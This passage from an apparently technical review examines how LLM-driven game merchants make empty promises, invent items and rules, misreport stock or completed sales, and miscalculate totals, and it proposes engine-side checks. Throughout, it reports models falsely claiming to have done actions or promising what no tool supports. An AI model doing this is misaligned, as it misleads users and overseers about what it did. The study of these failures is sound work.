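In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out after the current turn. The chandler's offer to send a lantern tomorrow is empty both because the game has no deliveries and because the model won't run tomorrow unless something triggers it. They call a promise unanchored if a suitable tool exists but the agent doesn't call it in the same turn. A tester can detect either fault immediately from the reply, the function calls and the list of available tools. Agents that break agreements for profit are harder to catch, because the tester has to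 wait and see what they do.

To measure these faults, Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar favours to chat assistants with different tools. When the assistants had no tools and no information about their own limits, four openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise, or claimed to have already done the task, in 45.9% of replies, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. A shopkeeper in a game would probably have a lower rate, because every request in the test was of a kind that invites a promise. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. The gap is still large, and this matters for games because they tend to use small models. Using a stronger model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because every model tested sometimes promised an action without calling the tool available for it.

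Game characters show the same fault. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) describes an entry in a competition for NPCs that converse in character and call game functions, such as searching the stock or equipping an item. Teams in this track all had to use OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, so they could improve only the prompts. The team examined 13 turns. The character missed a necessary function call in six of them, and in five of those six it had started talking first. In one example, a player asks to join a quest to escort merchants, and the character replies, "Great! You are accepted," without calling any function.

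The team tried four ways of improving on a baseline prompt. The first added details about the character's role and surroundings. The second added handwritten advice on using the functions. For the third, language models repeatedly criticised and rewrote the prompt. The fourth was a short set of rules, of which the most important was to call the function before saying anything. The competition scored function use and conversation separately, with these results:

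| Prompt | Overall | Function use | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.597 |
| Role details | 0.523 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| Handwritten advice | 0.533 | 0.448 | 0.617 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.613 |
| Rules | 0.571 | 0.531 | 0.611 |

The rules raised the score for function use by a fifth without spoiling the conversation, but the absolute level is still poor. In the team's own check of the best system, the function's name and all its arguments (the details it needs, such as which item) matched the reference exactly in only 23.1% of cases. In the corrected version of the quest example, the character now calls a function before confirming that the player has joined, but that function only looks up basic information about a quest. Nothing in the example enrols the player. A rule that demands some call before any speech can therefore still allow a false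 promise, even if the character has looked up the quest first.

### Limiting what a character may grant

Kim and colleagues suggest the simplest remedy, which is to remove reciprocity, the tactic that encourages gifts. But a designer may want a merchant who occasionally adds a free item, and removing reciprocity doesn't prevent promises that have other causes. A more dependable approach is to list what the character may give and have the engine enforce the list.

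Some commercial selling agents already work from such a list. Pier39's *Nash Setup*, a guide for online shops, shows a product with a list price of $199, a lowest price of $165 and five permitted sweeteners, including faster shipping worth about $15, an accessory kit worth $29 and a $30 credit towards a future order. The items on a list also need a combined limit, because an agent that sold at the lowest price and added those three sweeteners would give up another $74 in retail value, leaving the shop with the equivalent of $91.

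For the chandler, the designer might permit one free lamp wick per purchase, worth two coins, and a free lantern only for players who have repaired the lighthouse. Each permitted offer needs an item that exists in the game, a value, a condition and a limit per player. The shop as a whole also needs a daily budget to cap the loss from an unforeseen fault. Such limits are uncommon in research systems. Mian and colleagues found a cap on how much a character could do or generate in only three of the 42 papers they examined.

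The list has to be in the engine's code as well as in the prompt, because a model can overlook its instructions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a shop in San Francisco forgot a policy it had written itself. If the model can grant something only through a function call that the engine checks, the engine can block a forbidden grant even when the model forgets the rule.

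*Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live multiplayer game that restricts its characters in a similar way. In early versions, characters overcommitted or attempted things impossible in the game world. The developers now let the model choose only from 378 ready-made behaviours. Software compares the model's wording with the behaviours' names, picks the closest match, and substitutes a safe default if nothing is close enough. This works well enough for a wave or an insult, but the closest match for a gift could be the wrong item, so for gifts the engine should accept only an exact item code.

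It should also refuse before the player has heard the offer. If the engine checks a gift only when the sale goes through, the player may already have agreed to a higher price because of it. So the offer itself has to be a function call, and the character should speak only after the engine has answered:

1. The model requests permission to offer a wick and generates no dialogue yet.
2. The engine checks the list, the stock and the budget. It either reserves a wick for this player or returns a refusal with the reason.
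3. The model receives the answer and generates the chandler's line.
4. If the player accepts the deal, the engine transfers the reserved wick together with the goods.

This order adds a delay, because the model has to run twice before the player gets a reply. A developer can cover the pause with a fixed line such as "Let me see what's in the back," which doesn't commit the shop to anything. The engine should also log every refusal, as the system in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) does with invalid actions. A studio could then count attempted giveaways, at least those the model requests properly, which would supply a figure that MART lacks.

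The model can still mention a lantern in step 3 when the engine has approved only a wick. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) reports a version of this problem in a game world where software checks every proposed change for format, permission and rules. The same model call produces both the proposed change and the narration, but nothing checks the narration. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. Generating the speech after approval gives the model the right facts, but the model can still depart from them.

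Tang and colleagues compared three ways of preventing false promises in the text itself. Telling the small models what their software could do cut failures nearly in half when no suitable tool existed, but made no difference when a scheduling tool was available. A stricter instruction to use a tool or say no removed most failures, but caused the most refusals of requests the models could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and rewriting the suspect ones removed even more failures with fewer needless refusals, but each rewrite required another model call. The checker tends to flag too much, so some harmless remarks in a shop would be rewritten, though most players would never notice.

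A developer can also show the binding terms outside the dialogue. When the chandler makes an offer, the engine displays a panel with the goods, the total and any approved gift, all copied from the game record. A player who hears about a lantern but sees only a wick in the panel can ask about it before paying.

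## Invented goods, events and rules

In another of MART's test negotiations, the customer asked for the Conjurer's Bracers, a real item in *World of Warcraft Classic*. The merchant, played by the prompted model with 1 billion parameters, replied that the bracers were not available but that the shop had a special promotion on the "Conjurer's Sigil Cloak", which does not exist in the game. A few lines later, the merchant congratulated the customer on owning the cloak.

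Kim and colleagues present the exchange as a single improvisation. It contains three errors, and each conflicts with a different part of the game record:

- **A false stock report.** The merchant said it had no bracers, although its prompt described them and gave their price, because they were the item it was supposed to sell.
- **An invented item.** The merchant offered a cloak that is missing from the game's list of items.
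- **A false report of an action.** The merchant announced a sale. In a running game, the player's bag and purse would show that nothing had changed hands.

A check for one of these errors can easily miss the others. Software that looks up every item the merchant mentions would reject the cloak but accept the remark about the bracers, since the bracers exist. The false stock report is the hardest of the three to notice in play, because the player believes it and leaves, and the game records no failed sale.

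An invented item also has no true price to constrain the merchant's figures. In MART's example of a faulty discount, the same model prices the same cloak at 1,569 gold, roughly 275 times the price of the most expensive real item in the researchers' data.

The simulated customer did not object to any of this. It had come to buy bracers, but it thanked the merchant for the invoice and said it looked forward to receiving the goods. Such a sale could even count towards the merchant's agreement rate.

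### Why models invent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invention to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to generate text that resembles an enormous collection of existing text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the task of sorting plausible statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns each statement a probability, and software can label every statement above a certain threshold as true. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

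error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of true statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. For a person's birthday, V/E is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

Sorting true statements from false ones is easy when the true ones follow a pattern, as correct spellings do, but hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. For such facts, the proof sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

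Like birthdays, the names of game items are arbitrary. "Conjurer's Bracers" and "Conjurer's Sigil Cloak" are equally good names for a wizard's clothes, and nothing in the wording shows which of them Blizzard created. The stock of a shop in a new game is even harder for a model to get right, because it appears nowhere in the training text. A game has a fixed list of contents, but the model has learned from descriptions of many kinds of fantasy merchant, so most of the goods that such merchants might plausibly sell are wrong for any particular shop.

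The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8, and admitting ignorance would be the better choice. Human preferences can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

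Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs*, describe a game character that began inventing quest rewards after training. They trained the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, for the same competition as Ruangtanusak and colleagues, using an AI judge's scores as the training reward. The judge's instructions had headings for adherence to the scenario, believability, consistency of persona and flow of dialogue, but none for factual accuracy. In one test, a player asks what a guild gives for completing quests, and the correct answer is gold and no special items. Before the training, the character said that the guild did not provide weapons or items directly. Afterwards it promised rare items, and perhaps a unique weapon for a dangerous quest, which is an invented rule that a player might spend hours acting on. The judge preferred the trained model in 85.4% of comparisons,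 but the model's role-play score in the competition fell from 0.61 to 0.60.

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that makes it decline to answer by default, which a signal for familiar names switches off. They suggest that many hallucinations occur when the signal does this by mistake. A name made of stock fantasy words might well trigger the signal, though this is a guess. *H-Neurons* (2025) links hallucination to particular neurons that also make a model too eager to complete a task, and traces them to pretraining. That claim is less secure because, as a later re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), points out, the original study did not directly measure whether the same neurons were involved in different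 tasks.

Permission to say "I don't know" isn't enough to stop a model from guessing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models medical questions whose correct answer was unavailable and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The most cautious model, GPT-4o, chose it only 38.2% of the time. Using a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, is not an obvious remedy. Reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than others in *PhantomBench* (2026), although giving them more room to reason did not raise the rates.

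*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found some sign of progress when it tested 17 models on requests for code involving things that cannot or do not exist. Confident fabrications made up 66% of the hallucinations. But the three models that hallucinated least expressed some doubt in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. If a merchant in a game expresses doubt about having an item, the player at least has a reason to check.

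### Inventing despite the evidence

Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate concerns facts that a model has to recall from its training. A merchant with a stock list in its prompt only has to read the list. MART's merchant denied having bracers that its prompt described, so ignorance is not the whole problem.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested agents at moments like this, when the information needed for a correct decision was available to them. The benchmark covers office software, websites and programming, not games. Its three-part division of hallucinated actions nevertheless carries over easily to a shop:

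| What the action contradicts | Example in the benchmark | Equivalent for the ship's chandler |
|---|---|---|
| The task instructions | Using functions that the agent has made up | Applying a sailors' discount that the shop's rules don't mention |
| The history of the interaction | Repeating a step that is already complete | Asking which oil the player wants after the player has chosen |
| What the agent can currently observe | Clicking a button that isn't on the page | Offering whale oil that isn't on the stock list |

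Zhang and colleagues distinguish inventions from ordinary mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the website has made an error but hasn't invented anything.

To build the benchmark, the team ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for situations that often led to invention. They settled on six:

- questions that the agent lacks the information to answer;
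- actions that fail to have the expected effect;
- goals that are impossible to reach;
- vague or misleading instructions;
- histories that contain repetition or errors;
- pop-up distractions.

At each such moment, the researchers saved a "snapshot" of everything the agent could see. They later gave the snapshots to different models and asked for only the next action. Every model therefore faced exactly the same situation, whereas two live runs soon diverge. The researchers also used OpenAI's o4-mini to create further test cases by rewriting parts of the snapshots, and to judge each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

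Across 13 models, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 25.7% for DeepSeek-reasoner, which could not process some of the longest snapshots, to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o hallucinated slightly more often (33.9%) than the much smaller, freely available Qwen2.5-32B (32.4%), but that gap means little because o4-mini's labels matched human labels in only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. Rates varied much more between situations. Models hallucinated in at most 15% of the pop-up cases but in 35% to 65% of those with an impossible goal, such as filling in a field that the form doesn't have. A merchant faces a similar situation when a customer asks for something the shop doesn't sell.

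Two of the benchmark's cases closely resemble the cloak conversation. In one, an agent asks a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The agent cannot know this, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat answered anyway, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went back to its user to ask. In the other, an agent tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mike a message about Mark's password. MART's merchant likewise announced a sale that had not taken place.

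These rates are far higher than a developer should expect from a shop in ordinary trade, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moments when a model is likely to invent something. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. However, the team kept only snapshots with enough evidence for a faithful decision, so missing information can't explain the failures. Developers can expect a stock list to reduce invention but not eliminate it.

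### Contradictions and lost memory

Players notice some inventions only when the character contradicts itself. Suppose the chandler tells a player that the harbour authority has banned whale oil, and on a later visit offers to order some. The game has no such ban, so the chandler's first remark was an invented rule, but the player had no reason to doubt it until the chandler offered the oil.

Characters forget what they have said because a model's input has limited room. In the studies reviewed by Mian and colleagues, every attempt to give characters a longer memory had the same problem: the input fills up, summaries of older conversation lose detail, and the character eventually contradicts itself. A summary might keep the fact that the player asked about oil but drop the ban. None of the reviewed systems kept a character consistent across sessions for long. A model can fail even with a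 complete history. When MIRAGE-Bench's snapshots contained a string of pointless repetitions, Llama 3.1 70B failed in 59% of cases.

Developers can avoid relying on memory for facts in the game record. GROMIT, one of the systems in Mian and colleagues' review, builds a new description of the scene each time it calls the model, so old mistakes do not accumulate. The drawback is that the system loses anything a character has said that is not in the game record. For example, a shopkeeper built this way would always have the right stock but would not remember earlier conversations with a customer.

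The alternative is to save what the character says. In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang and colleagues store the whole game world as structured files that persist between sessions. They call the main danger "unvalidated writes". If the model can record any change without a check, errors enter the world's official state and contradictions build up. Saving the whale-oil ban this way would make the character repeat the same error consistently.

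Players can't be relied on to catch inventions that contradict nothing they have heard. Figueiredo and Elumeze cite earlier studies in which players quickly noticed contradictions. But in Rahmati and Zhao's detective game, the suspect claimed to have stopped at a 24-hour depot that the game doesn't contain, and players had no way to know this. Serious errors were nearly three times as common in the version without the clue system, yet players' ratings of the two versions showed no statistically significant difference on any of nine questions. Rahmati and Zhao had expected players to miss such errors, so they counted them from the transcripts. A studio that relies on player complaints will probably undercount its characters' inventions.

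### The SayBerryGames trading experiments

The clearest figures on goods in a game shop come from two studies by a team at SayBerryGames, a South Korean game developer. Kim and colleagues ran the first, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* reports the second. In both, one language model played the merchant and another played the customer, or "virtual player". Both roles used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, unless a test required a different model.

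The merchant had 20 items in stock, and the game had another 32 that the shop did not sell. In one scenario, the customer asked for up to six items drawn at random from both groups, in quantities of one to five. In the other, the customer asked for advice, such as what to buy for a fight with goblins. The customer could also haggle, change the order or leave without buying. The first study had 100 dialogues for each scenario, averaging five or six exchanges each. The second had 300 for each scenario.

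The merchant's prompt contained two lists. One named all 52 items, so that the merchant could chat about the wider game world. The other gave the shop's own stock, with quantities and prices, and the prompt told the merchant to use only this list when trading. In each reply, the model had to state the stage of the conversation, such as showing goods, making an offer or asking for confirmation. It put the items under discussion in a separate field beside the spoken line. When it first offered a price, it wrote a placeholder for the total, and the game's software filled in the correct sum. The studies focused mainly on correct totals and confirmation before a sale, but the first also measured whether the merchant stuck to its stock.

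In the first scenario, 95.05% of 485 trade replies listed only sellable items, which leaves 24 faulty replies. In the second, 95.88% of 534 did, which leaves 22. If each of the 24 came from a different dialogue, almost a quarter of the customers in the first scenario would have received one. The most common fault was an unsellable item with a price of zero or no price.

The model may have entered zero to indicate that the shop didn't sell the item, and the spoken line may have been correct. Even so, an engine that acts on this field would give the item away. The 95% score covers only the item field, so it doesn't measure how often the merchant told the truth. A merchant that praised an imaginary cloak aloud but left it out of the field would pass.

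The team reports no made-up item names, so the errors involved real items that this shop didn't stock. That is a much milder fault than the one in MART, and the two lists probably helped. But the team didn't test the same merchant without the lists, and the model may also explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is far stronger than a Llama with 1 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that a much larger inventory might be harder for the model to handle.

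### What each fix fails to catch

A stock list in the prompt is the easiest remedy and should be tried first. It works better for a shop with 20 items than for a trader who might carry any of the 3,270 items in MART's data. A list of goods also won't stop the chandler from inventing a harbour regulation or a shipwreck last week.

Retrieval keeps the prompt smaller by including only the relevant entries. The MART paper recommends it against improvised items but does not test it. The competition data reproduced in *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue* (2025) includes an example that uses a function call. When a customer wants a more reliable weapon, the merchant is supposed to search the stock for that description before answering. But if the search misses a suitable sword, the merchant will say that it has none, which recreates the false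 stock report. Rahmati and Zhao found ordinary text-matching search too weak for their game because players used pronouns and hints, so they had a language model choose the relevant clue instead.

In their error counts, adding the retrieved, approved clue to the prompt cut the suspect's invented alibis from about 88 to 13, but invented people, places and leads only from about 42 to 27. The model took its main point from the clue but still made up details around it. Retrieval also sometimes caused an invention. When the system retrieved a clue that didn't fit the conversation, the suspect might introduce it by falsely claiming that the detective had mentioned it first.

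A database check, like the one the chandler's engine runs on every offer, would have blocked both the cloak and the zero prices. The check is ordinary code, so the same offer always gets the same result. But it may also refuse a legitimate sale. The SayBerryGames team notes that a lookup fails if the model writes "sleeping_bag_01" when the correct code is "sleeping_bag". Huang and Lian's competition entry reduces such failures by tidying up the model's function calls before checking them against the game's data.

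Speech is much harder to check than item codes. A program can search a sentence for names it knows, but an invented name won't be among them. A second language model could pick out every product the merchant mentions, but it would add delay and make some mistakes. Neither method catches a false "we're out of bracers" unless the software also compares refusals with the stock. To prevent false reports of a sale, as with unsupported promises, the engine needs to act before the character speaks.

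The last option is the approval step that MART proposed but did not test, which would let good inventions into the game. For the cloak, someone would have to decide what it does, what it looks like and whether it makes an existing quest reward pointless. A human can't do that mid-conversation. The studio could let software approve simple variants of existing items immediately and hold anything more ambitious for a later update. MART's appraiser could suggest a price for a designer to check, but the merchant that asked 1,569 gold should not set it.

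An approved item must also be added to the game record, or the merchant may deny next week that the cloak exists. Approval is of little use for invented events, because a studio can add a cloak far more easily than a shipwreck that other characters ought to remember. It also comes too late for a player who has already acted on the false statement.

No studio can review everything its characters make up. The statements to check first are those a player might act on, by paying, travelling or giving up on a purchase. Examples are the claim about the depot in the detective game and Claudius's instruction to customers to use a payment account it had invented.

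## Wrong prices and totals

The merchant that invented the Conjurer's Sigil Cloak also miscalculated its price. In the exchange that Kim and colleagues give as MART's example of an arithmetic error, the merchant puts the original price at 1,569 gold, offers 15% off and arrives at 1,455. The correct price would be 1,333.65 gold. The merchant took off only about 7.3%, so a customer who trusted the figure would have overpaid by 121.35 gold.

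The original price of 1,569 gold also looks wrong, because the most expensive item in the researchers' data costs about 5.7 gold. In coppers, 1,569 would be an ordinary price, since the median is 1,238. The team had converted all its prices to coppers, so the merchant may have taken a plausible figure in coppers and labelled it as gold. This is a guess, because the printed example leaves out the price in the merchant's prompt. But writing gold instead of coppers multiplies a price by 10,000, and a calculator won't catch the mistake, because 15% off 1,569 is 1,333.65 in any currency.

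### Why models get sums wrong

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Someone taking 15% off 1,569 on paper would find 10%, add half of that to get 15%, and subtract the result from 1,569. If a model playing a merchant states the new price without writing out these steps, it has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit.

Models also appear to add differently from schoolchildren. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models MART used, that track the ones digit of a sum, and others that track the tens digit. Experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggest that models process each digit position largely separately and handle carries by some other mechanism. Researchers have traced many wrong sums to carries.

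One reason is that a model writes from left to right, and the first digit of the answer can depend on every carry to its right. People adding on paper start with the ones column, so they know each carry by the time they need it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sums of three-digit numbers. The models' mistakes were consistent with a shortcut in which the model looks only one column ahead when it chooses a digit.

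If a player buys two items for 147 and 293 coppers, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13. That guarantees a carry, so the total begins with 4 and the shortcut works. If the items cost 147 and 255 coppers, the tens digits add up to 9, and whether they produce a carry depends on the ones digits, which the shortcut ignores. The correct total is 402, but the shortcut can't determine whether it begins with 3 or 4. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, struggled with the first digit in precisely these cases.

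Larger baskets are harder to total. With two prices, the shortcut fails only if the digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens for one random pair in ten. With four prices, the carry can be as high as 3, and it is uncertain for nine different column totals, which come up in about 30% of random cases. All three models became much less accurate as Baeumel and colleagues increased the number of prices.

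*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Wen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, 10,000 times, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read quantities from the model's internal activity. To get the carry into a column, the model seems to estimate how much the columns to its right are worth and round down. In 147 + 255, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 102, or 1.02 hundreds, so a slight underestimate takes the value below 1 and the carry is lost. In 147 + 293, they add up to 1.40 hundreds, so a slight underestimate doesn't change the carry. With the noise that Wen and colleagues estimated, their formula predicts that the model would lose the carry about a third of the time in the first sum and almost never in the second.

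The real error rate followed this pattern, peaking wherever the estimate was close to a whole number. The team also built a procedure that recalculates doubtful digits from the probes' readings, and it got 86.7% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% with the true carries but only to 90.5% with the true column sums, so the carries were the main weakness. However, ten-digit numbers are much longer than shop prices, and the noise may be lower in shorter sums.

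Stronger models make similar mistakes, but mostly with numbers much longer than shop prices, which have at most five digits in MART's data. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) told leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Many wrong answers contained a misjudged carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10. In many others, the model had added the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. These two faults accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

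### Writing out the steps

A model calculates much better if it writes down its intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. Each result becomes part of the text that the model reads before it continues, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) measured the difference on 800 school word problems that take two to eight steps. One set of instructions asked for a direct answer of at most 32 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The other asked for written reasoning and allowed up to 2,048 tokens.

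| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% |

Written reasoning added less than five percentage points to every model's score on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. The large gains therefore seem to come from the reasoning steps rather than from a longer reply.

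The evidence in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) suggests that, at least for short arithmetic problems, the model does not find the answer silently and then write the steps for show. Before the model began its reasoning, a probe could read the intermediate result correctly only 64% of the time and the final answer 32% of the time. In the earlier study that the paper re-examines, the figures were 95% to 100% once the reasoning was under way. Replacing the model's internal state at the early stage also never changed the intermediate result it later wrote, although that check covered only 40 pairs of problems.

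Better training can't remove the need for written steps altogether. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens when each step depends on the one before and the number of steps grows with the problem. A basket of three items is small enough that a good model may well total it directly. But a merchant that handles long orders, percentage discounts and part-exchange in one sentence risks getting the total wrong.

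### Estimating prices

Even perfect arithmetic gives a wrong total if the prices are wrong. The safest source for a price is the game record. MART's appraiser is meant for items that the record doesn't price. Kim and colleagues tested it on 327 items:

| Appraiser | Average error, as printed | Replies without one usable price |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 1 billion parameters | 14.68 | 29.5% |
| Prompted, 8 billion | 4.34 | 20.5% |
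| Prompted, 405 billion | 1.34 | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 1 billion | 3.59 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion | 2.66 | None |

The unusable replies gave several prices, a range or no price. An engine can't charge a player "between 900 and 1,100 coppers", so it would have to request another price or refuse the sale. The fine-tuned appraisers always output a single number, though it can still be wrong. For the smallest model, the paper's text gives the rate of unusable replies as 29.05%, not 29.5%. The lower figure is probably right, because it corresponds to 95 of the 327 items.

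The average errors are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether they are fractions or percentages. Kim and colleagues define an error as the estimate minus the true price, divided by the true price, so an estimate of 1,500 coppers for an item worth 1,000 has an error of 0.5. Their formula doesn't multiply this by 100 to give a percentage, yet they treat the results as percentages in the text. The largest model's average error is 1.34. For an item worth 1,238 coppers, that is about 17 coppers if 1.34 is a percentage, or about 1,659 coppers (134%) if it is a fraction.

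Neither reading is satisfactory. An average error of 1.34% seems too low for a model that has seen only ten random examples, unless it had memorised the game's published prices. But an estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so an average error of 134% would require some very large overestimates. The paper instead reports a long tail of underestimates for the largest model. The averages may also leave out the unusable replies, which would make the prompted models look more accurate than they are. A studio should therefore test an appraiser on its own items before letting it set a price, rather than rely on these figures.

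### Letting the engine do the sum

Kim and colleagues suggest giving the merchant a calculator. Bie and colleagues' results support this, since a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs did far better on long sums. It still made some mistakes because it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

The two SayBerryGames studies of a game shop use a simpler method that avoids the copying. The model never writes the total when it first makes an offer:

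1. The model lists the items, quantities and unit prices in separate fields. In its spoken line, it writes a marker where the total belongs, as in "Two iron swords and a mana potion are [total] gold."
2. The game's software multiplies and adds the listed figures. With swords at 60 gold and potions at 30, the total is 150.
3. The software replaces the marker with 150, and the player sees the finished sentence.
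4. The finished sentence enters the conversation history, so the model reads the correct total before its next reply.

The real marker is the word PRICE between underscores. The team found that the model sometimes misspelled longer markers, so the software could fail to recognise them. The method needs only one call to the model, whereas having the model call a calculator as a function would usually require a second call to the model to put the result into words.

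The last step matters because a wrong total tends to persist. *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* prints a dialogue without the marker in which the merchant correctly prices two hunting traps at 150 gold, three ropes at 270 and four lanterns at 320, but gives the total as 770 instead of 740. A missed carry can't explain this error, since the tens digit is off by three. When the customer haggles, the merchant insists on 770. The customer then adds an axe for 1,200 gold, and the merchant correctly adds this to the wrong total and asks for 1,970.

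### How well the marker works

In both studies, Kim and colleagues at SayBerryGames compared merchants with and without the marker, using the conversations where the customer asks for particular items. They also tried structured output, a setting that forces the model's reply into a fixed format. Each cell below gives the first study's figure, then the second's. The last three columns are averages for the merchant's replies after an offer, where it haggles, asks for confirmation or completes the sale.

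| Merchant | Correct totals in offers | Correct totals in later replies | Tokens per reply | Reasoning tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% / 81.4% | 82.3% / 84.3% | 377 / 391 | 0 / 0 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| 2.5 Flash, structured output | 82.3% / 87.8% | 88.4% / 88.0% | 347 / 297 | 215 / 0.5 | 3.2 / 2.0 |
| 2.5 Flash, marker | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 99.3% | 378 / 398 | 0 / 0 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
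| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.4% / 48.7% | 67.3% / 59.0% | 393 / 412 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 2.8 |
| 2.0 Flash, marker | 100% / 100% | 91.8% / 90.4% | 396 / 405 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.9% | 382 / 413 | 1,715 / 1,313 | 21.0 / 18.6 |

The marker removed almost all of 2.5 Flash's wrong totals and made no practical difference to its speed or the length of its replies. Structured output helped much less, presumably because the model still has to do the arithmetic even when a fixed format keeps the fields in order.

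The perfect scores for offers don't show that the unit prices or quantities were right, because the researchers counted a total as correct if it matched the items, quantities and unit prices listed in the same reply. With the marker, the software calculates the total from that list, so the two can hardly disagree. If the ship's chandler listed three flasks of oil at 25 coins each instead of 20, the software would produce 75, and the reply would count as correct. It would also count as correct if the customer had asked for four flasks. A developer can prevent the first error by having the software use the item's code to look up the unit price in the game record and ignore the price the model wrote.

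The figures for later replies are more useful to a developer, because the model writes those totals itself. The prompt allows the marker only in offers, so that the merchant can name its own price when it haggles. In the second study, 2.5 Flash with the marker got seven of 1,025 later totals wrong. According to the researchers, these errors occurred when a customer changed the order and haggled at the same time. In one case, a customer had asked for five adventurer's kits and five healing potions, then added two lanterns and offered 1,000 gold for everything. The merchant correctly priced the three lines at 750, 250 and 320 gold, which add up to 1,320, but then said, "it's not 1320 gold, it's 1370 gold."

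Gemini 2.0 Flash is a better guide to what a weaker model would do. It got almost one in ten later totals wrong, even when the opening total in the history was correct.

Neither study covers discounts, the subject of MART's example, in much detail. In the printed dialogues, the merchant refuses every attempt to haggle, so it never has to calculate a percentage. To cover discounts, the developer could add a field for the percentage, allow the marker during haggling and have the engine calculate the reduced price. The developer would also need a rounding rule. If the chandler gives 10% off three lamp wicks at two coins each, the price is 5.4 coins, and the harbour has no smaller coin.

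### Five totals in one conversation

A merchant states a price several times in one sale. Without the marker, 2.5 Flash gave 475 priced replies in the first study's 100 conversations and 1,688 in the second study's 300, or about five per conversation. If each total has the same chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is the accuracy raised to the fifth power.

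| Merchant | Accuracy in later replies, second study | Chance that five totals are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 84.3% | 0.843⁵ ≈ 43% |
| 2.5 Flash, marker | 99.3% | 0.993⁵ ≈ 97% |
| 2.0 Flash | 59.0% | 0.590⁵ ≈ 7% |
| 2.0 Flash, marker | 90.4% | 0.904⁵ ≈ 60% |

At 84% accuracy, more than half of all customers would hear at least one wrong total in five replies. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because errors aren't independent. The merchant that said 770 repeated its mistake and then built on it, so wrong totals cluster in some conversations. The calculation also applies the accuracy of later replies to all five, although offers with the marker were 100% accurate. A tester can avoid both approximations by counting the conversations that contain at least one wrong total.

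### Accuracy, speed and cost

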